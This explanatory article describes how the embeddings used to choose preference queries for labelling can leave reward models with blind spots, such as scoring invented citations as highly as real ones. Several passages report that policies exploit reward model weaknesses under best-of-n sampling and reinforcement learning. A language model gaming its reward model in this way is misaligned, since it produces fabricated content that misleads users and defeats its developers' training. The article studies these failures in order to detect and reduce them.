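# How the embedding used to select preference queries shapes reward model blind spots

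## Reward models, preference queries and embeddings

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers of large language models use it in place of human judges because training produces far more responses than people could read. The network learns from comparisons in which a labeller reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

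Labels cost money and some comparisons are much more informative than others, so developers often use an algorithm to choose which ones to label. Many of these algorithms use embeddings, lists of numbers that a language model computes from texts, to find comparisons that are novel or uncertain. But two responses can have almost the same embedding even when people would judge them very differently.

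### Learning from comparisons

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers also use reward models without further training, by generating several responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. Errors in the reward model affect both uses. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a language model under training can exploit the weaknesses of its reward model instead of improving, and developers usually add a penalty for drifting far from the original model to limit this.

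A preference query is a prompt with two responses, sent to a labeller who chooses the one they prefer. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, point out that users and annotators are often better at choosing between two responses than at writing a good one. Relative judgements also tend to be easier and more reliable than absolute scores, according to *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026). Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a public dataset of such judgements. A user asked who the South African president was. One system answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The user preferred the second answer.

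To turn verdicts into rewards, developers mostly rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison:

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \text{sigmoid}(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two responses. Suppose the reward model gives the first response 2.0 and the second 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts about an 82% chance that a labeller will choose the first response. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's actual choice. It is about 0.20 if the labeller chose the first response and about 1.70 if the labeller chose the second. An unexpected choice therefore moves the two rewards together much more than an expected choice moves them apart.

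The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82 per cent, so a reward has meaning only in comparison with another. The formula also allows for disagreement between labellers, who disagree often. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between them at 60 to 75 per cent. Each label therefore provides one noisy yes or no, and a developer needs many of them.

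### Embeddings and pooling

An embedding turns a text of any length into a vector, a list of numbers that has the same length for every text. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the aim as capturing the text's meaning, so that a program can compare what two texts mean by comparing their vectors. The farther apart the vectors are, the more the texts should differ in meaning. The most common way to compare vectors is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

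The vector comes out of a language model, but not in one step. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a separate vector for each token in each of its layers. A response of 300 tokens leaves the last layer as 300 vectors. Pooling turns these into one, usually as a weighted sum

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$ and $\alpha_i$ its weight. Mean pooling gives every token the weight $1/n$. Last-token pooling gives the final token a weight of 1 and all the others 0. That sounds wasteful, but in the kind of language model that generates text, each token's vector draws only on the tokens up to that point, and the last token is the only one with the whole text behind it. Max pooling works differently and takes, for each position in the vector, the largest value that any token has there.

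The pooling method affects how strongly a short passage in a long text registers in the embedding. Suppose a citation takes up 15 of an answer's 300 tokens. Under mean pooling, those tokens contribute 5 per cent of the final vector, although the citation's real influence can be larger because the vectors of later tokens also draw on it. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) notes that mean pooling dilutes signals carried by only a few tokens, while max pooling strengthens them but is more sensitive to outliers. For last-token pooling, *Causal2Vec* (2025) cites two earlier studies in which the final vector depended heavily on tokens near the end of the text, so a citation in the second sentence of a long answer may affect the vector less than one in the last. The best method varied by topic in the tests in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*,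 with last-token pooling doing best on environmental topics and max pooling on social and governance topics.

A developer can take the vectors from the last layer of an ordinary language model, which was trained only to predict the next token, or use a dedicated embedding model. In *Qwen3 Embedding*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a family of embedding models from Qwen3 language models. They append an end-of-text marker and use the last layer's vector at that marker, which has 1,024 to 4,096 numbers depending on the size of the model. They train the model to raise the cosine similarity between a query and a relevant document and lower it between the query and other documents. Nearly all current embedding models go through some form of this contrastive training.

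The texts that the embedding places close together therefore depend on the pairs the developer trained it on. Typical pairs are a question and its answer, a title and its article, or a post and a comment on it, so training mostly rewards matching topics. The embedding captures whether people would approve of a text only to the extent that the training pairs reflect it.

### One round of active learning

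The arithmetic explains why anyone selects at all. With 65 responses to a single prompt there are 65 × 64 / 2 = 2,080 possible pairs, and a preference dataset has thousands of prompts. Active learning is the practice of choosing the next examples to label in the light of what the model has learned so far. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, ran it for reward models in rounds, and one round goes like this:

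1. *Pool.* They draw 500 prompts at random, each with ten responses that a language model has already written. Ten responses make 45 pairs, so there are 22,500 possible queries that compare two responses to the same prompt. A random sample of 20,000 comparisons forms the pool, the set of unlabelled queries from which the algorithm may choose.
2. *Selection rule.* A formula scores the candidates, using their embeddings, the current reward model's predictions, or both. The best-scoring batch goes forward. Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000.
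3. *Labels.* A labeller gives a verdict on each query in the batch. In these experiments an existing reward model played the labeller, a common shortcut that makes it cheap to repeat a run.
4. *Retraining.* The new verdicts join the old ones, and the reward model trains again on all of them. The next round's rule then works with the updated model.

The rule can only choose from what is in the pool, so if no response there contains an invented citation, no rule can get one labelled. Labellers read only the selected batch, so they never see a query that scores low in every round and have no chance to notice anything wrong with it.

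### Where the embedding enters

An embedding can enter this process in three places, and one system may use it in all of them.

The embedding can help choose the prompts for preference queries. Melo and colleagues compute a vector for each prompt from the last layer of the base language model, and their rule favours prompts in regions where few examples have been labelled. Because the vector contains no information about the responses, two queries that share a prompt get the same novelty score from this part of the rule, even if one compares an honest answer with a fabricated one and the other compares two honest answers. The rule compensates with a second score, which measures how uncertain the preference model is about the particular pair of responses.

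An embedding can also determine which response pairs are compared. The 65 responses above come from *TaP* (2025), a framework for generating preference data. It mean-pools the final layer of the language model Qwen2-7B to get one vector per response, sorts the vectors for each prompt into five clusters, and keeps one response from each cluster, normally the one nearest the centre. This leaves at most ten of the 2,080 possible pairs. If an honest response and a fabricated one fall into the same cluster, at most one is kept, so labellers cannot compare the two.

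Last, the embedding can be the reward model's own input. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Reusing Embeddings*, argue for this design because it reduces the computation that research requires. Their typical reward model is a small network, with fewer than 0.6 million parameters, that reads a fixed vector of 2,048 numbers for each prompt and response. The vector comes from a frozen backbone, a language model whose weights never change. Training on 10,000 comparisons took 28 seconds on an ordinary processor. The more usual design replaces a language model's output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjusts the model's internal weights as well. Training a two-billion-parameter language model this way took 4,755 seconds on a graphics processor, even with a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The small network matched the larger model's accuracy on a dataset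 about harmlessness but was less accurate on a dataset about helpfulness.

The selection embedding is the representation in which a rule measures distance, novelty or uncertainty when it chooses prompts or pairs. The reward representation is the set of features from which the final reward model computes its score. The two are sometimes closely tied. Melo and colleagues use one frozen language model to produce both the prompt vectors and the input to the preference model. Shen and colleagues apply several of their rules, including the two that did best, to the last hidden layer of the reward model itself. That layer changes with every retraining, but it is always computed from the same fixed embedding, and if two responses have identical vectors in that embedding, no later layer can distinguish them. Shen and colleagues list their scheme's reliance on a well-trained embedding model as a limitation.

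In other systems, the selection embedding differs from the one the final reward model uses. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collect responses from 30 language models and choose one pair per prompt using a group of small networks on a frozen backbone, with disagreement among the networks as the measure of uncertainty. For the final test, they train a new reward model on the resulting labels, starting from a different checkpoint, Tulu 3 8B. The selection embedding determines which pairs get labeled, but the new reward model can learn distinctions in the text that the selection embedding represented poorly.

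If a reward model takes only a frozen embedding as input, two responses with the same vector get the same reward. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts a preference of 50 per cent, and more labels cannot change that. A reward model that computes its own features from the text might learn the distinction from the same labels, provided that somebody collects them.

### Two answers that read alike

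Suppose a user asks whether magnesium helps people sleep, and wants a source. Two responses are each 300 tokens long, give the same cautious answer in the same friendly tone, and end with the same advice to ask a doctor. The first cites a real trial, but the second cites an invented one, with plausible authors, a real journal and a year. A labeller who looks up the references will prefer the first response.

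A response that cites a real paper and one that cites an invented paper may have nearly the same embedding. Blair, Procaccia and Tambe (2026) measured this sort of failure in *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics*. They took a statement that something "should be legal" because religion has no place in politics, and changed a few words so that it argued the opposite. A standard embedding model gave the reversed statement a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the original, but gave a paraphrase that agreed with the original only 0.82. Anyone who reads the reversed statement can see that it has changed sides, but an invented reference looks like a real one, so a reader has to know or check that the paper does not exist.

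A rule that selects pairs with very different vectors would rank this pair near the bottom of the pool. A rule that favours unfamiliar topics would also pass over it once the labelled set contained enough questions about supplements and sleep. The pair might therefore never reach a labeller. If so, the reward model might continue to score the invented trial as highly as the real one, or it might learn the difference from other comparisons, through a representation that keeps the two answers further apart.

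## What counts as a reward model blind spot

A reward model has a blind spot when its average accuracy looks good but it wrongly ranks a class of responses that a person could describe in words. For example, a reward model may agree with labellers on most comparisons but score answers that cite an invented study as highly as answers that cite a real one.

To measure a blind spot, a developer can collect pairs in which one response shows the behaviour, the other does not, and well-informed judges prefer the one without it. Accuracy of 50% on those pairs is no better than chance, and below 50% the reward model scores the worse response higher more often than not. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) give a definition that a program can compute. They rewrite responses so that two versions differ in a single attribute. The attribute counts as a bias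 if the reward model gives the version with it a higher reward on average, while a judge, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5, picks that version less than half the time. Other researchers use unit tests or the majority vote of three people as the standard. Whichever standard is used, an identified blind spot is only as reliable as that standard.

### Noise, scattered errors and real disagreement

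Random labelling mistakes do not usually create a blind spot. Suppose labellers would choose the honest answer 90% of the time, and a fault then flips 20% of all labels at random. The honest answer still wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the recorded comparisons. The reward difference that fits the labels under the Bradley-Terry formula shrinks from 2.20 to 1.05, but the honest answer still has the higher reward.

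Experiments with flipped labels mostly agree with this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that moderate rates of flipping did not significantly affect reward model accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped up to 50% of the labels in a public preference dataset, and flipping 10% lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. However, the effect depended heavily on which labels were wrong. An 86-million-parameter reward model reversed its ranking on 23% of pairs when Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences, and on 40% when Wu flipped the 30% with the closest preferences. Label errors that cluster on one kind of comparison can therefore damage a reward model in ways that scattered errors do not.

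A reward model can also be mediocre everywhere. If it is right 75% of the time on every kind of comparison, it makes many mistakes, but they don't favor any describable kind of response.

Disagreement between labellers is harder to separate from a blind spot. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) sorted the sources of disagreement into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from factors such as style or an underspecified task, rather than simple noise. If half of all labellers prefer a short answer and half a long one, a prediction near 50% is correct, so there is no wrong ranking to fix. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes variation that obscures a true label from variation that reflects people's beliefs and experiences. One way to apply this distinction is to give labellers the information they lacked. If two people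 disagree about the magnesium answers because only one of them looked up the trial, they will probably agree once both have seen the search results, but the results won't settle a disagreement about tone.

### What an average leaves out

Suppose invented citations decide 0.5% of comparisons, and the reward model gets all of these wrong and 75% of the rest right. Its overall accuracy is 0.995 × 75% ≈ 74.6%.

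An ordinary test set would not reveal the difference. With 1,865 comparisons, sampling error alone shifts a measured accuracy of 75% by about one percentage point, while the blind spot lowers it by less than 0.4 points. A developer would need about 53,000 random comparisons for that gap to reach two standard errors, and would then learn only that accuracy was slightly low. Ten comparisons that test the behaviour directly are far more informative, because a reward model that was right on 75% of such pairs would get all ten wrong only about once in a million tries.

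Breaking a score down by subject helps only if the behaviour matches one of the categories. Invented citations, for example, can turn up under medicine, law or history. A breakdown by type of error can work better. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge whether a computer-using agent has finished its task, sorted wrong verdicts this way. In every family of judges, the dominant error was accepting an incomplete task as a success, which average accuracy had not shown. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that pessimistic evaluations of reward models predict later results better than average performance does.

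### Three causes and a test to separate them

A reward model can develop a blind spot for invented citations in at least three ways. The selection rule may never have sent labellers a pair of answers in which one cites a real source and the other an invented one. The reward representation may not distinguish real citations from invented ones, so the part of the network that computes the score cannot separate them. Or labellers may have read such pairs, failed to look up the reference, and chosen the answer with the more impressive source.

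A developer can separate these by experiment. They first write a few hundred minimal pairs, have people who know the facts label them, and hold back half for testing. They then search the existing training labels for comparisons that depend on the same behaviour, and finally retrain the reward model.

| Cause | Existing labels on the behaviour | Retrain with correct labels, same features | Retrain with correct labels, new features |
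|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Few or none | Errors on held-back pairs fall | Not needed |
| Representation | Any number | Errors stay near or above 50% | Errors fall |
| Misled labellers | Many, mostly favouring the worse response | Errors fall once correct labels replace the old ones | Not needed |

Retraining with the same features needs a control that uses the same number of labels on randomly chosen queries. If the control closes the gap just as well, the reward model was merely short of data. The test is cleanest with a frozen backbone, because training that adjusts the language model's own weights also changes the features. A success could then mean either that the features already captured the distinction or that the new labels created it. A blind spot can also have more than one cause. For example, a developer might find that no labeller had seen the behaviour, collect labels, and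 then discover that the labellers misjudge it.

A missing feature can be recognised by chance-level accuracy on minimal pairs, where the two responses differ only in that feature. Their vectors are identical, so the reward model gives them identical rewards. It can be consistently wrong only when the responses also differ in something else that affects the score, such as length.

### Documented failures

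*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of this. A reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score only to 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

*RM-Bench* tests this systematically on chat, code, mathematics and safety. For most of the benchmark, GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect response, so a reward model cannot succeed by recognising the stronger writer. Each response comes in three versions (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting), which gives nine comparisons per prompt. The best of nearly 40 reward models, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 70.1%. It scored 89.0% when style favoured the correct answer, 74.7% when the styles matched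 and 46.6% when style favoured the wrong answer (28.4% on mathematics). These results show that style misleads reward models, but not whether the fault lies in training data, features or labellers.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests ten leading reward models on an existing benchmark altered by 28 transformations, such as paraphrases, typing errors and extra quotation marks, that leave the correct ranking unchanged. In the original benchmark's mathematics questions, every correct answer put its result in a box and every incorrect answer put it under a heading. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, one reward model's accuracy fell from above 95% to 73%. They suspect that reward models overfit to such artefacts, but they did not check the models' training sets for them. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced its average loss of accuracy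 on ordinary chat from 15.3 points to 7.9.

Even a benchmark that looks demanding can contain such cues. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains, mostly unpublished questions from real users. The reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, and models score about 20 points lower than on the first RewardBench. The top model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on staying on topic but only 66.3% on following precise instructions. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the benchmark's data for shortcuts and found that apologetic refusals strongly predicted the right choice in the safety domain, as did formatting headers in the factuality domain. Part of a good score may therefore come from surface features.

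Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models, using different preference data and different base models. One preference dataset helped most with safety and another with factuality, while on mathematics the base model mattered far more than the data. These results show that both the data and the base model can affect a domain's score, but they do not explain any particular mistake.

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, and collected three human votes on each of 100 pairs per attribute. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested vagueness or jargon. To look for a cause, the researchers examined the public dataset on which all four reward models had trained. In a sample of 2,500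 of its comparisons where only one response used lists or similar structure, labellers had chosen the structured one 65.5% of the time; the figure for jargon was 54.4%.

These are correlations, and 54.4% is a weak one to explain errors on more than half of the jargon pairs. The group's second experiment is better evidence. They fine-tuned the reward models on new comparisons in which the biased response always lost. Disagreement with people fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but rose slightly for structure and flattery. So suitable labels could correct much of the fault for vagueness and jargon. The result does not show that the original features already held the distinction, because fine-tuning can also change the features.

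Bharadwaj and colleagues chose their five attributes in advance, whereas Wang and colleagues had a language model propose the biases. It read sampled responses with their rewards, suggested attributes that might raise the score, and refined the promising ones over several rounds. They tested Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2. The search produced 17 candidates across 20 topics, and 10 held up on unseen data. One of them was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics.

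Another case is close to the magnesium example. When users asked about plausible events that never happened, the reward model gave higher rewards to answers that quoted a named official or agency without a source. Wang and colleagues then added invented details to the answers, which raised the reward by 2.52 on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a 93% chance that the answer with the invented details is preferred. The judge chose that answer only 16% of the time. The same reward model scores 84.6% on the factuality domain of RewardBench 2. Wang and colleagues did not trace the cause. Their method also tends to miss attributes that are rare in the sampled responses, which are the ones an average is least likely to reveal.

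Another automatic search, *RewardExplainer* (2026), extracted six suspected weaknesses from 50 scored pairs, including a preference for prestigious language. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use the reward model itself to help generate responses that it misjudges, so nobody has to name an attribute first. They accept incomplete coverage because widening the search made the generated text less readable.

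A few projects have examined the internal features of reward models. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that accuracy dropped by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. They computed the average difference between the final-layer vectors of hedged and direct answers, then removed that direction from the features, which reduced the bias and preserved general accuracy. The features had therefore separated hedged from direct answers, and the fault was in how the reward depended on the difference. The reward models also favoured agreement with users who were wrong in 24 to 63% of cases. The same method failed to fix this because it also removed justified agreement. *BiasReducer* (2026) similarly edited only the final scoring layer of five reward models and gained 8.3 points on the hard part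 of RM-Bench, so some of the missing information was already in their features. Neither result shows how the biases arose in training.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest evidence of where a reward model's biases come from. Ten open reward models favoured different human values depending on the language model each was built on. The differences remained when the researchers trained reward models on different base models while controlling the source and quantity of the preference data. This finding concerns values and may not carry over to factual errors.

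The evidence on labellers shows how easily bad labels could go unnoticed. Wu asked 50 people to choose between two responses and then, on some trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They missed 91% of the swaps. Wu also notes that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, changed the preferred response in nearly half of its examples and was found only by manual inspection months after release. Neither case links a specific blind spot to labellers who believed a false answer.

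### Why a rare error matters under optimisation

A blind spot that affects 0.5% of comparisons has little effect on how a reward model ranks a fixed set of responses. But developers use reward models to choose the highest-scoring responses, and an overrated response is more likely to be among them.

Suppose that 0.5% of a language model's responses contain an invented citation, and that the reward model always scores these highest. A developer generates $n$ responses to each prompt and keeps the best one, a method called best-of-n. The chance that the chosen response has an invented citation is the chance that at least one of the $n$ does:

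$$1 - 0.995^{\,n}$$

If the reward model misjudges a group of responses that makes up 0.5% of the output, the chance of sampling at least one of them is 8% with 16 responses, 27% with 64, and 72% with 256. The direction of the error matters. If the reward model always scored these responses lowest, best-of-n would almost never return one, and if they were actually good, the developer would lose at most 0.5% of the output.

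Reinforcement learning has a similar effect on the policy, the language model being trained. Let $\beta$ be the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. If the reward model overrates a behaviour by $\Delta$ and gives all other responses equal reward, the best policy multiplies the odds of that behaviour by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$. For $\Delta = 2$ and $\beta = 0.5$, invented citations rise from 0.5% to about 22% of responses. Halving $\beta$ to 0.25 raises them to about 94%.

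*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) made the general problem measurable by using a "gold" reward model in place of human labellers, who are expensive. Gao and colleagues trained a second reward model, the proxy, on the gold model's labels, then optimised a policy against the proxy. According to the summary in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose and then declined as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues also varied the amount of preference data but found no clean law for its effect.

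*Rubric Dropout* (2026) found the same pattern with rewards based on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria. On a difficult set of medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. By step 600 the policy was worse than at step 240.

Curves like these show that the two scores diverge, but not which responses are responsible. A case study in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) identifies them, attributing over-optimisation to a reward model that had learned to give high scores to apologies. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that a visual reward model for robots had hidden errors on the subset of behaviour that optimisation amplified.

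A reward model can be inaccurate without doing harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every score, which leaves the order of the responses unchanged. The harm depends on whether the errors favour behaviours that optimisation can reach. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) therefore criticises ordinary accuracy for counting all wrong rankings as equally harmful. Measures that weight errors by the harm they do usually predicted the trained policy's performance better, although the correlation could still be weak. Malik and colleagues found that average scores on RewardBench 2 closely tracked results under best-of-n, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. But under reinforcement learning, reward models with scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good policies.

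Some blind spots never matter because the policy never produces the responses they affect. Wang and colleagues raise this point about their own findings. If a language model puts triple spaces between its words once in a million responses, best-of-64 will return such a response about once in 16,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning may never sample one to reward. Invented citations are a greater risk, since language models already write them without being rewarded for it.

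## How selection rules use an embedding

Rules for selecting preference queries come mainly from experimental design, image classification and bandit theory, and they use the embedding in different ways.

### Optimal design

Optimal design is the part of statistics that deals with choosing measurements before making them. For rewards, it starts from a simplifying assumption. Each response has a feature vector $\phi$, and its reward is a weighted sum of the features, $w^\top \phi$. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, so a query matters only through its difference vector $z$:

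$$z = \phi_1 - \phi_2, \qquad p = \text{sigmoid}(w^\top z)$$

Here $p$ is the predicted probability that a labeller prefers the first response. Anything the two vectors have in common cancels out of $z$. For example, if both responses answer the same question about magnesium, whatever the topic adds equally to both vectors cancels. Shen and colleagues also compared answers to different prompts, where the difference in topic remains in $z$.

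Fitting the weights to the labels is now an ordinary logistic regression, and statisticians have a standard measure of how precisely a set of labels would determine the weights. It is the Fisher information:

$$I = \sum_i p_i (1 - p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$$

The matrix $z_i z_i^\top$ records the direction and length of the difference between the two responses. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ is the variance of the label, which is 0.25 when the model considers both outcomes equally likely, 0.09 when it is 90% sure and about 0.01 when it is 99% sure. Shen and colleagues compare a very uneven query to a chess match between a world champion and a beginner, from which you learn little about either player.

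D-optimal selection chooses the batch that gives this matrix the largest determinant. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain the reason geometrically. The plausible values of the weights form an ellipsoid whose volume shrinks as the determinant grows. The determinant is zero if the labels give no information about some direction, so a batch scores badly if the responses in every query differ in the same way.

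Nobody can try every batch of 125 from a pool of 20,000, so developers need a shortcut. Liu and colleagues pick queries one at a time, and choose the labeller for each query along with it. Leaving aside the choice of labeller, let $H$ be the information from the queries already labelled. Adding one more query multiplies the determinant by

$$1 + p(1-p)\, z^\top H^{-1} z$$

Suppose there are only two features, and past labels have supplied 10 units of information about the first and 1 unit about the second. A query whose responses differ by 1 in the first feature, with $p = 0.5$, raises the determinant by 2.5%. The same difference in the second feature raises it by 25%, because the past labels gave less information about that feature. If the model already predicts the answer with 95% probability, that 25% gain falls to 4.75%. If the responses differ by only 0.1 in the second feature, the gain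 is 0.25% even at $p = 0.5$, because it scales with the square of the difference.

Shen and colleagues use a different shortcut. They give every candidate in the pool a weight of 1, calculate how quickly the determinant would fall as each weight shrinks, and keep the candidates with the steepest fall. This leads to the same expression, $p(1-p)\, z^\top H^{-1} z$, but with $H$ computed from the whole pool. The method is fast, but a candidate's score doesn't depend on what else is in the batch. Two nearly identical queries can therefore both be selected, even though the second would raise the exact determinant by a smaller factor.

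The rule has several variants:

- *Counting past data.* The basic version judges each new batch as if it were the only data. The past-aware version adds the Fisher information from earlier rounds before taking the determinant, so a direction that old labels already cover counts for less.
- *The design matrix.* This version drops the factor $p(1-p)$ and maximises the determinant of $\sum_i z_i z_i^\top$. Shen and colleagues adapted it from *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024), which extends a classical theorem about choosing single vectors to choosing whole lists of items for people to judge. It needs no predictions, so with a fixed embedding a developer can run it before any labels exist. The price is that a query with an obvious answer gets as much credit as an open one, and Liu and colleagues point out that the resulting design may not be optimal for Bradley-Terry labels.
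- *Last-layer features.* Most reward models are not linear in the embedding. The one in Shen and colleagues' experiments passes it through three hidden layers, and only the final step is a weighted sum. They therefore use the output of the last hidden layer as $\phi$.

Using last-layer features changes how differences between responses are measured, because earlier labels have helped shape those features. If training has made the hidden layers insensitive to some distinction, $z$ will be short for a pair that differs only in that respect, even when the two responses are well separated in the original embedding. Shen and colleagues conjecture that the method works because pretrained embeddings are already close to linear in the reward.

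*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* objects to optimal design on other grounds. If the aim is to rank pairs correctly, it matters where the confidence interval for a reward difference lies as well as how wide it is. Take one pair with an estimated difference of 3, plus or minus 2, and another with 0.3, plus or minus 0.5. The first interval is wider, but it lies entirely above zero, so the model already knows which response is better. The second includes zero. The paper's alternative divides the width by the size of the reward difference, which gives about 0.7 for the first pair and 1.7 for the second, so the second has priority. (The true difference is unknown, so an algorithm has to work with estimates.)

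I'd expect no reader to miss that this objection hits the design matrix hardest.

The full D-optimal rule weights each pair by $p(1-p)$, so it already discounts pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts confidently. The weight is about 0.24 at a predicted reward difference of 0.3 and 0.05 at a difference of 3.

### Coverage and typicality

Other rules ignore predictions and treat selection as a problem of covering a space with points. The best known is k-centre selection, which *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) introduced for image classifiers. It looks for a batch that makes the largest distance from any example to its nearest labelled example as small as possible:

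$$\min_{\text{batch}} \; \max_i \; \min_{j \in \text{labelled} \,\cup\, \text{batch}} \; \text{distance}(x_i, x_j)$$

Solving this exactly is impractical for large pools, but a greedy procedure gets within a factor of two of the best possible distance. It finds the example farthest from everything labelled so far, adds it to the batch, and repeats. Suppose the embedding is a single line, with a labelled example at 0 and unlabelled ones at 1, 2, 6, 6.1 and 10. The procedure picks 10 first, then 6, which is now 4 away from its nearest labelled neighbour, farther than any other. The example at 6.1 is then only 0.1 from a labelled one, so the procedure picks it last.

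To justify the rule, the paper proves that if similar inputs have similar losses and the model fits its labelled examples perfectly, the covering distance limits how far the average loss on the whole dataset can exceed the loss on the labelled part. Under this bound, a new label helps only if it reduces the covering distance. So the argument relies on the embedding placing examples close together only when they should have similar labels. The paper measures distance between activations in the classifier's final fully connected layer, and retrains the classifier from scratch after each round. It also describes a version of the rule that may leave one example in 10,000 uncovered, so that a few outliers don't use up the labelling budget.

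K-centre selection favours isolated examples. TypiClust, from *Active Learning on a Budget* (2022), does the opposite and looks for examples in crowded regions. It is meant for the stage when labels are very scarce. An example's typicality is the inverse of its average distance to its $K$ nearest neighbours:

$$\text{typicality}(x) = \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_{x_i \in K\text{-NN}(x)} \lVert x - x_i \rVert \right)^{-1}$$

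An example with neighbours at distances 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 has a typicality of 5. One with neighbours at 2, 3 and 4 has a typicality of about 0.33. The most typical examples tend to sit next to each other, so the method also needs a way to spread its choices out. It has three steps:

1. Train a network on the unlabelled pool with a task that needs no human labels, and use its second-to-last layer as the embedding.
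2. Divide the data into as many clusters as there are existing labels plus new queries. With 1,000 labels and a batch of 125, this makes 1,125 clusters, so at least 125 of them contain no labelled example.
3. Take the 125 largest of those uncovered clusters and select the most typical example from each.

Both methods come from work on images, where each example is one picture. A preference query has a prompt and two responses, so a developer has to decide which vector should represent it. Prompt vectors spread the labels over topics, while response vectors spread them over kinds of answer, as in the clustering step of *TaP*. Difference vectors are closest to what the reward model learns from, but swapping the two responses turns $z$ into $-z$, and ordinary distance treats these as two different points although the query is the same. Optimal design avoids this problem because $zz^\top$ is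 the same for both.

The name "coreset" can also mislead because it refers to two different methods. In the 2017 paper, it means k-centre selection, but the Coreset rule that Shen and colleagues tested looks for a small subset that would train nearly the same model as the full dataset.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task from different starting points. Where the models disagree, the data does not yet determine the answer. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, describe the most common way to select queries with an ensemble, which is to pick the query whose predicted label varies most across the models.

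Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) measures the same thing with entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. If $p_k$ is the prediction of model $k$ out of $K$, and $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy, the score is

$$U = \mathcal{H}\!\left( \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} p_k \right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k} \mathcal{H}(p_k)$$

The first term is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction, and the second is the average uncertainty of the individual models. Suppose two models give the first response a 90% and a 10% chance of winning. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, but each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is the difference, 0.53 bits. If both models predict 50%, the score is 0, because both expect labellers to split and another label would add little information. This matters for preference data, where labellers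 often disagree for reasons that more data cannot remove.

Because training several large language models would take a lot of compute, Melo and colleagues train an ensemble of small networks, each with a few million parameters, on top of one frozen language model. They compute the vectors for every prompt and response once and reuse them. All the networks receive the same vectors, so they can only disagree about distinctions that those vectors contain. BALD therefore depends on the embedding even though it never measures a distance in it. Zhou and Biyik, who work on simulated control tasks, avoid the ensemble by sampling many versions of one network from a small subspace of its weights.

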